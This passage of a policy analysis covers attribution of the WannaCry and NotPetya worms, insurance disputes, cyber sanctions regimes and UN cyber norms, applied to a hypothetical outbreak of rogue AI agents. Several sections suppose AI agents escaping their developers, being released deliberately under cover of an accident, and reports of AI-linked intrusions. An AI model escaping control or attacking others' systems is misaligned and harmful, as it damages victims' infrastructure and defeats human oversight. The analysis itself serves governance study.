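| | WannaCry | NotPetya |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 12 May 2017 | 27 June 2017 |
| First government accusation | Britain, 27 October (day 168) | Ukraine, 1 July (day 4) |
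| US accusation | 18 December (day 220) | 15 February 2018 (day 233) |
| Accused | North Korea | Russia's military |
| Other accusers | Britain, Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Japan | Britain, Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Denmark, Estonia, Lithuania, Ukraine |
| First US charges made public | September 2018 (day 482) | October 2020 (day 1,210) |

Bossert accused North Korea in a newspaper article on 18 December and took questions the next day. He said the conclusion rested on technical links to known North Korean tools, habits and infrastructure, some of which he could not share. Asked whether the government had been too slow, he replied that the harm from a mistake would have outweighed the benefit of a quick answer. He said the other accusing governments had seen the American analysis. South Korea, a frequent target of the North's hackers, was not among the governments he listed. Its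 president was then trying to persuade the North to take part in the Winter Olympics.

North Korea denied the charge. Bossert admitted that the United States had few penalties left to impose because it had already used almost every lever "short of starving the people of North Korea to death". The most practical step had come a week earlier, when Facebook closed accounts the hackers used and Microsoft disrupted some of their operations.

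Britain led the accusation over NotPetya. The Foreign Office statement *Foreign Office Minister condemns Russia for NotPetya attacks* blamed the Russian military and said the attack had "masqueraded as a criminal enterprise". British experts considered Russian responsibility "almost certain", which means a probability of at least 95% on the government's scale, according to the FCDO (the renamed Foreign Office). The statement contained no technical evidence, and neither did the four-sentence statement the White House issued hours later.

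President Putin's spokesman called the accusation that Russia was behind NotPetya part of a "Russophobic campaign", according to SecurityWeek's *U.S., Canada, Australia Attribute NotPetya Attack to Russia*. The Russian embassy in London said the accusation was "not backed by any evidence" (TASS's *Russian embassy calls UK Foreign Office’s accusations an attempt to demonize Russia* (2018)).

The Council on Foreign Relations' *NotPetya* lists nine governments that eventually accused Russia. France and Germany were not among them, even though the French building-materials company Saint-Gobain was a major victim. The EU did not blame anyone for either worm until it imposed sanctions in 2020. Some of the nine governments relied at least partly on others' findings. Canada said it had made its own assessment, and Australia combined its own intelligence with advice from the United States and Britain,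 but New Zealand seems to have relied entirely on its partners.

American prosecutors published evidence later. In September 2018 they released a 179-page complaint against Park Jin Hyok, a North Korean programmer, which traced email accounts and code that connected WannaCry to earlier attacks. In October 2020 they charged six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, over NotPetya and other operations. None of the seven men is publicly known to have been arrested. The documents let outsiders check much more of the American case, but those on NotPetya came more than three years after the attack.

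It is hard to show that the accusations changed either government's behaviour. North Korean hackers went on stealing money and the GRU went on attacking Ukraine. When reporters asked what the promised "international consequences" for Russia would be, an American official replied, "We are not going to forecast our moves" (Government Executive's *White House Threatens 'Consequences' for 2017 Russian Cyberattack* (2018)). However, neither state is publicly known to have released another worm on this scale. The accusations may have contributed to that, as may the damage NotPetya did to Rosneft and other Russian companies.

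### EternalBlue and the blame on Washington

The US National Security Agency (NSA) found the Windows flaw that the EternalBlue code exploited and, according to former officials, used it for more than five years without telling Microsoft. It appears to have warned the company only after learning that someone had stolen the code. Microsoft released a fix on 14 March 2017. A month later, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, which WannaCry and NotPetya both then used.

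WannaCry spread using an exploit leaked from the NSA, which gave other governments and Microsoft someone to blame long before the United States named North Korea. They also used the leak to support things they already wanted. On 14 May, two days after WannaCry appeared, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared the leak to the theft of Tomahawk missiles from the American military. He wanted governments to report flaws to software companies instead of hoarding them. The next day Putin cited Microsoft to argue that the trouble had started with American intelligence and that Russia had nothing to do with it. China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, said the NSA should take some of the blame and that Washington had no credible evidence to justify its restrictions on Chinese technology companies.

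At the December briefing, a reporter asked Bossert how much the NSA was to blame. "No, not at all," he said. He argued that North Korea had turned a flaw into a weapon and used it recklessly. He added that the government reported about 90% of the flaws it found and kept the rest for carefully chosen purposes. By then Smith supported the accusation against North Korea.

Bossert's answer was too generous to the NSA. If the agency had reported the flaw when it began using it, Microsoft would have fixed it while it still supported Windows XP, and most computers would have had the fix years before the leak. But the computers' owners were also at fault. The National Audit Office found that most infected NHS devices ran Windows 7, for which a fix had been available for two months. The NHS's technology agency had told trusts to install it on 17 March and again on 28 April. The people who released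 the worm still bear most of the responsibility, because they carried out the attack.

The argument over EternalBlue does not seem to have slowed the technical work, perhaps because it concerned American policy rather than the worm, but it did help Russia change the subject. After an outbreak of rogue agents, governments could complain in the same way about the country that produced the underlying model, or about an agency that had kept quiet about a flaw the agents used.

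### Merck's insurers and the definition of war

Merck said NotPetya had cost it $1.4 billion and claimed the money under its property insurance, but several of its insurers refused to pay. The policies excluded losses from "hostile or warlike action" by a government or its agents, and the insurers argued that NotPetya was a Russian attack on Ukraine. The accusations of February 2018 therefore gave insurers a reason to refuse claims from the attack's victims, an effect the accusing governments had probably not intended.

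Merck disputed that Russia was responsible. It also argued that the exclusion, whose wording was decades old, was meant for armed conflict. A New Jersey judge agreed with the second argument in December 2021, and an appeals court upheld the ruling in May 2023. The appeals court held that the exclusion required some kind of military action and did not cover an attack on a civilian company's accounting software, so it made no difference whether Russia had written the worm. With about $700 million still in dispute, the insurers appealed again but settled in January 2024, just before the state's supreme court was due to hear the case. Mondelez, a food company, had a similar dispute with its insurer, Zurich, over $100 million, which they settled in October 2022.

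Attribution nearly decided who paid, but the courts ruled on other grounds. Insurers have since tried to prevent that from happening again. Since March 2023, Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, has required its members to exclude the most serious state-backed attacks from stand-alone cyber policies. Under one set of model clauses, the main test is whether the government of the country where the damaged computers are has blamed another state.

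A minister who accuses a foreign state could leave domestic companies without insurance, but a minister who stays silent could be accused of protecting those companies. After an outbreak, the insured companies would want the government to describe the agents as rogue, while insurers would benefit financially if a state were found to be behind them. Both sides would hire experts, and a court might take years to settle the dispute.

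### Whether to publish the evidence

Rid and Buchanan argued in *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2014) that "attribution is what states make of it". They divided attribution into three levels. Technical investigators ask how an intrusion worked, operational analysts ask what kind of attacker could have organised it, and political leaders ask who was responsible and why. Uncertainty grows from one level to the next, because code can show how a worm spreads but rarely shows who ordered its release. How much effort a government puts into attribution depends on the damage and the political stakes.

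Rid and Buchanan wanted governments to publish more. They expected this to make accusations more credible, let other experts improve the analysis and help defenders recognise the next attack. They also warned that in a crisis, political events may move faster than investigators.

Florian Egloff, a political scientist, was less convinced that publishing evidence wins the argument. In *Contested public attributions of cyber incidents and the role of academia*, he examined the 2014 hacking of Sony Pictures. The FBI blamed North Korea 25 days after the attack became public, but described its evidence only in general terms, and many security experts doubted its conclusion. The FBI director then revealed that the hackers had sometimes forgotten to hide their internet addresses. Sceptics immediately offered other explanations for that too. Egloff thought that pointing to partial evidence had weakened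 the government's case.

He saw the joint accusation over NotPetya as another way to gain credibility. If governments will not show their evidence, they can at least show that other governments have seen it and agree. This works best with people who already trust those governments, and it probably persuaded few people in Russia. Agreement among close intelligence partners is also weaker confirmation than this approach assumes, because if New Zealand repeats a mistaken British finding, both are wrong for the same reason.

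The disagreement is partly about how much to publish. The FBI published too little about the Sony hack to answer the questions its evidence raised. The later complaint against Park was far more detailed and much harder to dismiss. Rupp (2024) argues in *Striking the Right Balance* that governments should explain their accusations, since detail lets other states, journalists and security experts check them. She notes that Russia and China now make public attributions too. If Western governments expect others to accept their accusations without proof, they will find it harder to object when China does the same.

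### An independent body

Microsoft suggested an international attribution organisation in 2016 and commissioned RAND, an American research institute, to work out how one might function. *Stateless Attribution* (Davis, Boudreaux and colleagues), published in June 2017, three weeks after WannaCry, proposed a consortium of technical and policy experts, without government members, that would investigate major attacks and publish its findings. The Internet Governance Project (2017), an academic group, summarised the argument that findings would be more credible if they came from people on different sides of political divides and no state controlled them.

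There is a good case for an international attribution body, because most countries cannot investigate a worm like NotPetya themselves and have to choose whom to believe. The Federmann Cyber Security Center's *The Prospects for an International Attribution Mechanism for Cyber Operations* examined whether a credible process would also make it easier to respond lawfully. Researchers at NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia wanted something more modest, a joint investigation by the countries that the 2017 attacks had hit.

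The countries best able to help an independent attribution body have the least need for one. The United States can reach its own conclusions and persuade its allies privately, and such a body might one day investigate an American operation. Much of the best evidence comes from spying, and no agency would give that to a committee with Russian and Chinese members. Without it, the committee would have to rely on code and whatever victims chose to share. Security companies could supply a lot of evidence, but they sell products to governments and might hesitate to accuse a customer.

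An independent investigation would not guarantee that governments accept its findings either. In October 2017, investigators appointed by the UN and the chemical weapons watchdog blamed the Syrian government for a sarin attack. The next month Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed the renewal of the investigators' mandate, which ended their work.

These objections would be weaker after an accidental escape of AI agents. Investigators could ask where the agents came from and how they got out without accusing a government, much as air accident investigators look for the cause of a crash and leave guilt to the courts. A developer's logs could answer much of this, and sharing them would not reveal intelligence sources. The body would still need access to those logs, and it would have to exist before the incident, because nobody could recruit experts acceptable to both Washington and Beijing in the first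 week of an outbreak.

### Would anyone believe it was an accident?

If no state had written the software, the accused government could in principle prove its innocence by opening its records, and there would be no officers to indict. Other governments would have less reason to hide what they knew. But they would all first have to believe that nobody was behind the incident, and NotPetya gives them good reason to doubt that, because it was disguised as criminal ransomware and several governments later attributed it to the Russian military.

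NotPetya looked like ransomware. It demanded $300 and gave victims a single email address to contact. A German email provider closed that account on the first day, but paying would not have recovered victims' files anyway, because the worm kept no usable record of the key needed to restore them. Within a few days, analysts concluded that its purpose was destruction. The GRU had disguised a military operation as a crime. In February 2018 the agency attacked the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea with software that contained false clues pointing to North Korea. A government willing to do this could also release an AI agent on purpose and call it an escaped experiment.

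A false story about an AI agent might be believed for longer than NotPetya's ransom note was. NotPetya's code showed that the note was false, because a real criminal would have kept the keys needed to decrypt victims' files. An agent might consist of a standard open-weight model with ordinary tools, and its instructions might exist only on the machine where someone started it. Either a state or a careless hobbyist could delete those instructions, so their absence would not by itself show who was responsible.

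An accident can also be mistaken for an attack. The hackers behind WannaCry made little effort to collect ransoms or to unlock computers for people who paid, and they left in a kill switch that anyone could trigger. Bossert concluded that they had wanted to cause chaos. Some security researchers suspected at the time that the worm had escaped before it was finished, which would fit the same facts. North Korea would be responsible in either case, since its hackers wrote the worm, but an accident and an attack call for different responses. Even after seven months of work, the United States had better evidence of who was responsible than of what they intended.

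The pattern of victims might not help much in deciding whom to blame. Bossert explained that WannaCry's spread reflected the quality of each country's defences, not the attacker's choice of targets. The same would probably be true of rogue agents. NotPetya's concentration in Ukraine was a stronger clue, but an agent released by accident would also be concentrated somewhere at first. A suspected government would not clear itself by pointing to its own losses, either. Britain blamed Russia for NotPetya even though it acknowledged that the attack had damaged Russian businesses.

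An early disclosure would be more convincing if it were also risky to make. Australia believed the Medicare intrusion was unintended largely because OpenAI reported and explained it. A Chinese developer that did the same, and let foreign experts examine its logs within days, would be taking a risk that a government with something to hide would probably avoid. Such disclosure could not work for an open-weight model released by an unknown person, because the developer would have no logs of the incident.

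Governments might still settle on an explanation before the evidence arrived. Egloff cites the political scientist Marcus Schulzke, who argued that people dislike uncertainty after a frightening event and tend to blame an existing enemy. Ukraine correctly accused Russia within four days of NotPetya, while the two countries were fighting in the Donbas. If the worm had been an escaped AI agent that happened to start in Kyiv, Ukraine would have had nearly the same reasons to accuse Russia, and Russia would have issued the same denial.

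## Cyber sanctions as the penalty that follows attribution

In March 2018, a month after blaming Russia for NotPetya, the United States imposed sanctions on the GRU, the military intelligence agency behind the worm. The EU took until July 2020 to sanction the GRU unit responsible. Sanctions are the usual penalty for foreign hackers whom nobody can arrest. They have hindered some criminals, but there is little evidence that they deter states. Sanctions must also name a person, company or agency, which is a problem if nobody controls the software that did the damage.

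### How the four regimes work

The American cyber sanctions regime is the oldest. Executive Order 13694 (White House, 2015) declared a national emergency over cyberattacks from abroad and let the Treasury freeze the property of those responsible. President Obama extended the order to election interference in December 2016, and President Biden widened it again in January 2025. The EU created its own regime in 2019, Britain did so when it left the EU's at the end of 2020, and Australia followed in December 2021.

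The tests below come from the White House's *Executive Order on Strengthening and Promoting Innovation in the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2025), the EU's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2019/797*, the UK's *Cyber (Sanctions) (EU Exit) Regulations 2020* and the *Snapshot Significant Cyber Incidents Sanctions Framework* from DFAT, Australia's foreign ministry.

| | Who decides | Whom they can list | Standard of proof |
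|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Treasury secretary, after consulting the attorney general and secretary of state | Anyone foreign who is responsible for, complicit in or supports harmful cyber activity from abroad | Reason to believe |
| EU | All 27 governments | Anyone responsible for, supporting or facilitating an attack with a significant effect, "by action or omission" | Stated grounds that EU courts can review |
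| Britain | Foreign secretary | Anyone involved in harmful cyber activity, including by supplying technology that could contribute to it | Reasonable grounds to suspect |
| Australia | Foreign minister, with the attorney-general's agreement | Anyone who caused, assisted with or was complicit in a significant cyber incident | The minister is satisfied |

All four standards are lower than the standard of proof in a criminal trial. American officials can also show a court classified evidence in private. EU judges will annul a listing that has no solid factual basis, so European governments have a reason to rely on evidence they can disclose.

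Britain can act faster against someone whom the United States, the EU, Australia or Canada has already sanctioned. Under an urgent procedure, the foreign secretary can list that person first and then has up to 112 days to find Britain's own grounds for the listing.

A listing freezes the target's assets, forbids people under the government's jurisdiction to send it money and usually bars listed individuals from entering the country. In Britain, breaking the main financial rules can lead to seven years in prison, according to the UK Government's *Cyber sanctions*. An American listing is the most disruptive because so many online services are American. Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge at the International Criminal Court, lost the use of her Amazon account, credit card and Microsoft-hosted email after the United States listed her under a different sanctions programme (Whittaker, 2026, *It sure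 looks like the Trump administration is weaponizing sanctions*).

The EU's cyber sanctions list had 19 people and seven entities in May 2026, according to Digital Watch's *Council of the EU extends cyber sanctions framework until 2027*. In July, the Council of the EU's *Council Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1714* (2026) added eight people and four entities, bringing the totals to 27 and 11. Australia had listed 12 people and three entities by November 2025, according to the Australian Government (2026). The American list has hundreds of names.

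### One official or 27 governments

The US Treasury secretary must consult two colleagues before imposing cyber sanctions but does not need their consent, whereas any one EU government can block the addition of a name to the EU's list or the list's yearly renewal. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* shows only six rounds of listings up to July 2026, and none between October 2020 and June 2024, even though Russia invaded Ukraine during that time. The unanimity rule is probably part of the reason, but someone also has to propose each name and assemble the evidence.

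Outsiders have more reason to believe a case that 27 governments with different interests accept unanimously than one accepted by a single official. An American listing is easier to dismiss as political, especially since the current administration has used sanctions against judges. Whittaker argues that the administration is using sanctions to silence critics.

President Trump has suggested that officials could misuse cyber sanctions. In June 2025 the White House's *Sustaining Select Efforts to Strengthen the Nation's Cybersecurity* changed "any person" to "any foreign person" in the main criteria of the cyber sanctions order. Defense One's *Trump limits use of cyber rules to punish US hackers, election meddlers* (2025) reports that the change was meant to prevent "misuse against domestic political opponents". The change also prevents the Treasury from using these criteria against OpenAI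 or Anthropic, whatever their agents do. Other governments could still sanction these companies, at least in principle.

### The EU's first listings

On 30 July 2020 the EU used its new regime for the first time, listing six people and three entities over four operations.

| Operation | Whom the EU listed | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| WannaCry, May 2017 | Chosun Expo, a North Korean company | 38 months |
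| NotPetya, June 2017 | A GRU unit, the Main Centre for Special Technologies | 37 months |
| Cloud Hopper, theft of business secrets that security firms exposed in April 2017 | Two Chinese men and the company that had employed them | About 40 months from exposure |
| Attempt to hack the chemical weapons watchdog in The Hague, April 2018 | Four GRU officers | 27 months |

Slow attribution cannot explain all of the 27-month delay. Dutch intelligence officers caught the four Russians in The Hague during the attempt, and the EU's sanctions entries include their passport numbers. About 13 of the 27 months passed before the EU had a cyber sanctions regime, and the EU took another 14 months to use it. The United States had already sanctioned Chosun Expo in September 2018, under a separate order on North Korea.

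The Council of the EU gave only brief published reasons for the sanctions. It tied Chosun Expo to WannaCry through "the accounts used for the cyber-attacks" but did not identify those accounts. All six people on the list were sanctioned for the other two operations, and none for either worm.

The EU also avoided formally accusing any government. The preamble to its 2019 decision treats a sanctions listing as separate from attributing an attack to a state, which each member decides for itself. The distinction is rather artificial when the listed entity is part of the Russian army, but it allows a government that does not want a quarrel with Moscow or Beijing to vote for a listing. After an AI agent incident, the same distinction would let governments penalise a company without blaming its home country.

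### Media Land and the bulletproof hosts

If software has no operator, sanctions are most likely to target the companies that keep it online. Governments have already begun to sanction "bulletproof" hosts, which rent servers to criminals and promise to ignore complaints and police requests (Martin, 2026, *FBI seizes ‘bulletproof’ hosting site accused of facilitating child abuse, money laundering*).

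On 19 November 2025 the United States, Britain and Australia jointly sanctioned Media Land, a hosting company in St Petersburg. The EU sanctioned it on 13 July 2026, along with its owner, Alexander Volosovik, and a sister company, ML.Cloud. The next day, an American court unsealed charges against both companies and three Russians over attacks that caused more than $62 million in losses, according to Law360's *'Bulletproof Hosting' Providers Indicted For Aiding Hacks*.

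The EU found that Media Land had facilitated attacks since 2016 by hiding its customers' identities and resisting takedowns, and named three ransomware groups among those it had helped. It did not claim that the company had broken into any systems itself. A government would need the same reasoning to sanction a host that knowingly kept a rogue agent running. The EU also recorded Riga as ML.Cloud's place of registration, so that company was apparently within reach of the courts of Latvia, an EU member, which could have ordered more than an asset freeze.

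Sanctioned hosts try to carry on under other names. After the United States sanctioned a Russian host called Aeza in July 2025, its managers moved its infrastructure to a new company registered in Britain, which the US Treasury sanctioned that November. Customers can also move to other hosts. In 2026 another Russian-speaking host, Virtualine, took almost a fifth of the illicit income that researchers tracked, according to *Officials seize domain of top bulletproof hosting provider Virtualine* (Kapko, 2026). The FBI seized its domain in October.

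Sanctions may work better alongside a police operation. In May 2026, European police took down the servers of First VPN, a service that hid ransomware gangs' locations. In July, the United States sanctioned the company and its administrator in coordination with Britain (SC Media, *U.S. sanctions VPN provider and cryptor seller for aiding ransomware gangs*, 2026). The takedown cut off existing customers, and the sanctions should make it harder to rebuild the business.

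### Do sanctions change anyone's behaviour?

The GRU's record is the clearest evidence against sanctions as a deterrent. The United States put the agency on its cyber sanctions list in December 2016, and six months later the GRU released NotPetya. The EU listed the unit responsible for NotPetya in 2020, but wrote in its July 2026 listings that the same unit "remains active in carrying out cyber-attacks against the Union". The unit may have attacked less than it would have without sanctions, but nobody can observe the attacks it decided against. Intelligence officers who rarely travel to the West and keep no money there have little to lose from a listing.

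Research on other kinds of sanctions is only slightly more encouraging. In 2016 the political scientist Thomas Biersteker and colleagues judged that United Nations sanctions on particular people and organisations had changed the target's behaviour about 10% of the time. They had succeeded in constraining targets only a little over a quarter of the time, and in signalling disapproval about as often. Those sanctions mostly concerned wars and nuclear weapons, but they bound every UN member, so cyber sanctions from a few Western governments are unlikely to be more coercive.

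Criminals are more exposed to sanctions because they want to be paid. After the United States sanctioned the Russian gang Evil Corp in December 2019, American companies that paid it a ransom risked breaking the law. The sanctions evidently hurt the gang, but it adapted by using other groups' ransomware and new names so that victims would not know whom they were paying.

Ransomware payments fell from about $1.25 billion in 2023 to $814 million in 2024, according to Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency. In 2024 police seized the servers of LockBit, then the largest ransomware group, and three months later the United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned its leader. Payments to LockBit dropped sharply in the second half of the year. But the seizure may also have reduced payments, and more victims were refusing to pay any group, so it is impossible to say how much the sanctions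 contributed.

Australian officials seem to have become more modest about what sanctions can do. In October 2024, the Australian Government (2024) wrote that sanctions could have a "serious deterrent effect" on individuals. In February 2025, it used almost the same sentence but replaced "deterrent" with "disrupting" (Australian Government, 2025).

Sceptics conclude that cyber sanctions are mainly a signal, but defenders of the sanctions reply that signals help to build coalitions. Several countries outside the EU aligned with its regime within two months of its creation, according to European Sanctions' *3rd countries align with EU sanctions on cyber-attacks, Iran and Syria* (2019). The July 2026 listings were the first that the EU and Britain adopted in parallel under their cyber regimes, according to *Exposing Russia's malicious cyber ecosystem* (2026) from the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic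 service. NATO's governing council then called on Russia to stop, the Kyiv Independent reported.

Governments that prepare sanctions listings together have to compare evidence, and the contacts they make would be useful in a later emergency. But most of these governments already trusted each other. Containing an outbreak would also require help from China, and in March 2026 the EU added Chinese companies to its cyber sanctions list. Building coalitions against Russia and China could therefore make it harder to work with them on incidents where nobody is to blame.

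### Whom could governments list after an outbreak?

The United States has already tried to sanction software that nobody controlled. In August 2022 the Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash under Executive Order 13694. Tornado Cash mixes users' cryptocurrency to hide where it came from, and North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen money. Its core programs ran on a public network, and even their developers could not change or stop them. In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that the Treasury had no power to block these programs, because nobody could own or control them and they were therefore not property. The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list in March 2025.

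A rogue agent's copies might raise the same difficulty. Another court could decide differently, because the ruling binds lower courts in only three states and somebody may own the rights to the agent's model. But a listing would have little effect on the agent, which has no reason to obey it. Governments would more likely look for people who had helped the agent or failed to stop it. The table shows how far each regime's wording would allow sanctions on these people if the agent had escaped by accident. No court has ruled on these readings.

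| Possible target | United States | EU | Britain | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer whose agent escaped | Possible if foreign | Doubtful | Possible | Possible |
| Host that ignored warnings | Possible if foreign | Arguable | Possible | Arguable |
| Payment service that moved the agent's money | Possible if foreign | Arguable | Possible | Arguable |
| Government agency that refused to act | Difficult | Arguable | Possible | Difficult |

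Sanctions regimes differ in how easily they could reach a developer who did not intend harm. The American order covers activities that "have the purpose of or involve" disrupting computers, so it does not strictly require a harmful purpose. The British regulations cover unauthorised access that undermines a country's security, whether or not anyone intended this, and activity that affects many people "in an indiscriminate manner", which describes an outbreak well. Australia's test of causing an incident does not mention intent either, though DFAT says the aim is to "disrupt and frustrate" the perpetrators of malicious activity. The EU would find it hardest to sanction such a developer, because the preamble to its decision recommends focusing on attacks that are "wilfully carried out".

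A government could stretch some of this wording to cover the developer of an open-weight model that someone else had used. Britain can list a supplier of technology that "could contribute" to harmful activity, a phrase that, read literally, covers almost any capable model. A listing would cut the developer off from customers and suppliers, but it would not remove copies of the model that people had already downloaded.

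The 2026 listings described here targeted hackers, intelligence officers and businesses that served them. None targeted an AI developer or model provider over a cyberattack.

Hosts and payment services are easier targets. A host that keeps an agent running after a warning has made a deliberate choice, even if the agent's developer did not. That might be enough for an EU listing, because the EU can list people who facilitate an attack by omission. The United States can list foreign companies that provide "goods or services" in support of harmful activity, even if they do not know what the activity is. In 2021 the Treasury listed Suex, a cryptocurrency exchange that had handled ransomware payments. Sanctions could therefore apply to some hosts that the cybercrime treaties do not cover.

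States can sanction a government agency or its officials, but when they sanctioned Russia's GRU, it was for attacks the agency had carried out. Sanctioning a safe haven's officials for failing to act would be new. EU and British rules both cover omissions, but the EU would need all 27 members to agree. Sanctions would also give the safe haven's government even less reason to cooperate.

A badly timed listing could also obstruct containment. Under British guidance, anyone dealing with a listed company must stop immediately, and American rules are similar. If a foreign developer were listed, a security firm helping it trace its escaped agents might have to suspend the work until it obtained a licence. Governments can issue general licences that permit a category of dealings, so they could prepare one for containment work in advance and publish it on the same day as any listing.

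## The UN cyber norms and the duty to stop harm from national territory

Sanctions need a named target, but a government whose hospitals are under attack mainly wants the machines responsible switched off. If those machines are abroad, it has to ask the country that hosts them. Every UN member has accepted in principle that it should respond to such a request, as part of eleven voluntary norms for state behavior in cyberspace. Governments disagree about whether they also have a legal duty to act, and nobody wrote the norms or the older case law with rogue AI agents in mind.

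### Eleven norms and a permanent forum

Experts from 20 governments, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on the norms in 2015. The table gives them in shortened form.

| Norm | What states should do |
|---|---|
| (a) | Cooperate to make information technology more stable and secure |
| (b) | Consider all relevant information after an incident, including the difficulty of attribution |
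| (c) | Not knowingly let anyone use their territory for internationally wrongful acts |
| (d) | Help each other against criminal and terrorist uses of technology |
| (e) | Respect human rights online |
| (f) | Not intentionally damage critical infrastructure, such as power grids and hospitals |
| (g) | Protect their own critical infrastructure |
| (h) | Answer requests for help when another state's critical infrastructure is under attack |
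| (i) | Keep supply chains secure and try to stop malicious tools from spreading |
| (j) | Encourage the responsible reporting of software flaws |
| (k) | Not attack other states' emergency response teams, or use their own for attacks |

The norms did not immediately change how states behaved. On 23 December 2015, the day the General Assembly called on all members to follow them, hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 people in Ukraine. American prosecutors later charged officers of Russia's GRU over the attack. The NSA kept the flaw that EternalBlue exploited secret from Microsoft for at least another year.

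In June 2017, days before the NotPetya attack, a later group of experts failed to agree on how international law applied to cyberattacks. The General Assembly then set up two rival bodies. The United States favoured one, a group of 25 governments, and Russia proposed the other, a working group that every member state could join. Both reached consensus in 2021. The smaller group's report, the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts on Advancing Responsible State Behaviour* (2021), explains how states should apply each norm. A second working group reaffirmed all eleven norms in the United Nations' *UN OEWG 2021-2025 Final Report* (2025) and agreed on a permanent successor, the Global Mechanism.

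The Global Mechanism decides by consensus, so any government can block a decision. At its first meeting, in March 2026, Russia disputed how UN officials had nominated the chair, Egriselda López of El Salvador, according to Digital Watch's *UN kicks off Global Mechanism on ICT security, road ahead murky*. At the first full session, from 20 to 24 July, governments adopted agendas for two years, and López confirmed the officials who will run two thematic groups, one on threats to critical infrastructure and one on helping states build up their defences. The groups are due to hold their first meetings from 7 to 11 December.

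EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* (2026) reports that governments blocked 50 of the 92 outside organisations that applied to take part in the Mechanism. A single government can block an applicant without giving a reason. Many of the excluded organisations run networks or respond to incidents, so the Mechanism has shut out some of the people who would have to contain an outbreak.

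OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face was in the news during the July session. Yet UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* (2026), a summary by the UN's disarmament research institute, describes AI mainly as something that helps people attack faster and with less skill. Some delegations wanted to leave AI governance to other UN bodies. According to the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), an automatic transcript, Russia complained of "baseless accusations" on the last day, and Ukraine replied that public attribution was a joint protest against malicious behaviour. The session ended with a work plan.

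### What the norms on territory and assistance require

Norm (c) asks states not to "knowingly allow their territory to be used" for internationally wrongful acts involving information technology. In 2021, the experts said they expected the victim to notify the state where the activity originates, and that state to acknowledge the message and take reasonable steps, within its capacity, to investigate and end the activity. The state does not have to monitor everything on its networks, and if it lacks the capacity to respond, it may ask companies or other governments for help.

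The UN experts wrote that acknowledging a warning does not mean agreeing with it, and that a state is not responsible for an incident merely because it came from that state's territory. A government can therefore help without admitting responsibility. The experts also wrote that states should substantiate accusations of wrongful acts, which the first British and American statements on NotPetya did not do.

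Under norm (h), a state should respond when another state asks for help with malicious activity against its critical infrastructure, wherever the activity comes from. It should also respond to requests to reduce such activity coming from its own territory, with due regard for sovereignty. Each government decides which of its systems are critical. The state that receives a request should say promptly whether it can help and on what terms, but it need not guarantee a result. The United Nations experts added that helpers should not use the opportunity to attack the state they are helping. The warning is sensible, since the CIA used a vaccination campaign in Pakistan as cover for gathering intelligence.

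Governments have appealed to these ideas. In July 2021 President Biden said he had told President Putin that the United States expected Russia to act against ransomware gangs on its soil, even those the Russian state had not sponsored, if Washington supplied enough information. That expectation is almost identical to norm (c). Russia arrested the REvil suspects six months later, but its plans for Ukraine may explain the timing better than the norm does.

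### The directory of contact points

A government cannot ask for help unless it knows whom to contact. On 9 May 2024 the UN opened a global directory in which each member can list diplomatic and technical contact points. The UN secretariat tests the directory every six months by sending a "ping" message that the contacts are supposed to answer. It has also written an optional template for requests. In March 2025 officials took part in a four-day simulation to practise. Joining the directory is voluntary, and in July 2025 the UN working group was still urging some members to name a contact.

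A government can use the directory without a treaty or a criminal investigation, which is an advantage over the contact points in the cybercrime treaties. The United States and Russia, for example, could therefore use it to warn each other about an agent that nobody had released on purpose. Governments have agreed that technical requests should be "factual and objective", which ought to keep accusations out of messages about infected machines. Russia supports the directory too. *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), by the Russian information security association NAMIB, reports that Russia's delegation called in July for improvements to the directory and for legally binding agreements.

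EU Cyber Direct lists turning the directory into a working crisis tool among the Mechanism's likely tasks, which implies that the directory is not one yet. A successful ping shows that somebody reads the inbox, but not that this person can get a data centre to shut down a server outside working hours.

### Fumes, mines and servers

The legal argument for due diligence began with the *Trail Smelter* case. Fumes from a smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, drifted over the border and damaged farms and forests in Washington State. In 1941 an arbitral tribunal held that no state may permit the use of its territory in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state, if clear and convincing evidence establishes the injury. Canada had to pay even though a private company ran the smelter, smelting was lawful and nobody wanted to hurt the farmers. An accidental escape of an AI agent could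 be similar in all these respects. However, Canada had agreed to arbitration, so the case is less useful against a state that refuses to cooperate.

The *Corfu Channel* case began in October 1946, when two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters and more than 40 sailors died. The International Court of Justice never established who had laid the mines. It held Albania responsible in 1949 because Albania kept a close watch on the channel, so must have known about the mines, and had warned nobody. The judges said that a state must not knowingly let its territory be used for "acts contrary to the rights of other States", but that a state does not necessarily know about everything that happens on its territory.

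Britain also lost part of the case. Three weeks after the explosions, its navy swept the channel for mines without Albania's permission, and the court held that this violated Albanian sovereignty. A government that deleted rogue agents from another country's servers without consent could expect the same objection.

In 2017 a group of legal experts, invited by NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia, applied these principles to computers in the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*. The manual is influential but not legally binding. Under its Rule 6, a state must exercise due diligence in not letting anyone use its territory, or systems its government controls, for cyber operations that affect other states' rights and have serious adverse consequences for them. Under Rule 7, it must take all feasible measures to end such operations.

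### Is the duty binding in cyberspace?

Many governments say it is. CCDCOE's *Due diligence*, a collection of official statements kept by the same NATO centre, includes France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Switzerland, Japan and Costa Rica among them, along with the African Union. They generally argue that a state with the right to control its territory must also prevent others from using it to do harm. Estonia adds that without this duty, victims would be defenceless whenever they could not prove who had attacked them.

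The United States says it has not found enough evidence that states stop harm from their territory out of a sense of legal obligation, which customary international law requires. Britain points out that governments chose to call norm (c) non-binding. Israel argues that rules from environmental law do not transfer easily to networks that are mostly private and decentralised. New Zealand is "not yet convinced" that the duty exists in law, and Canada is still studying the question. China says no state shall knowingly allow activities that undermine "national security or interests", a phrase broad enough to cover criticism published from abroad.

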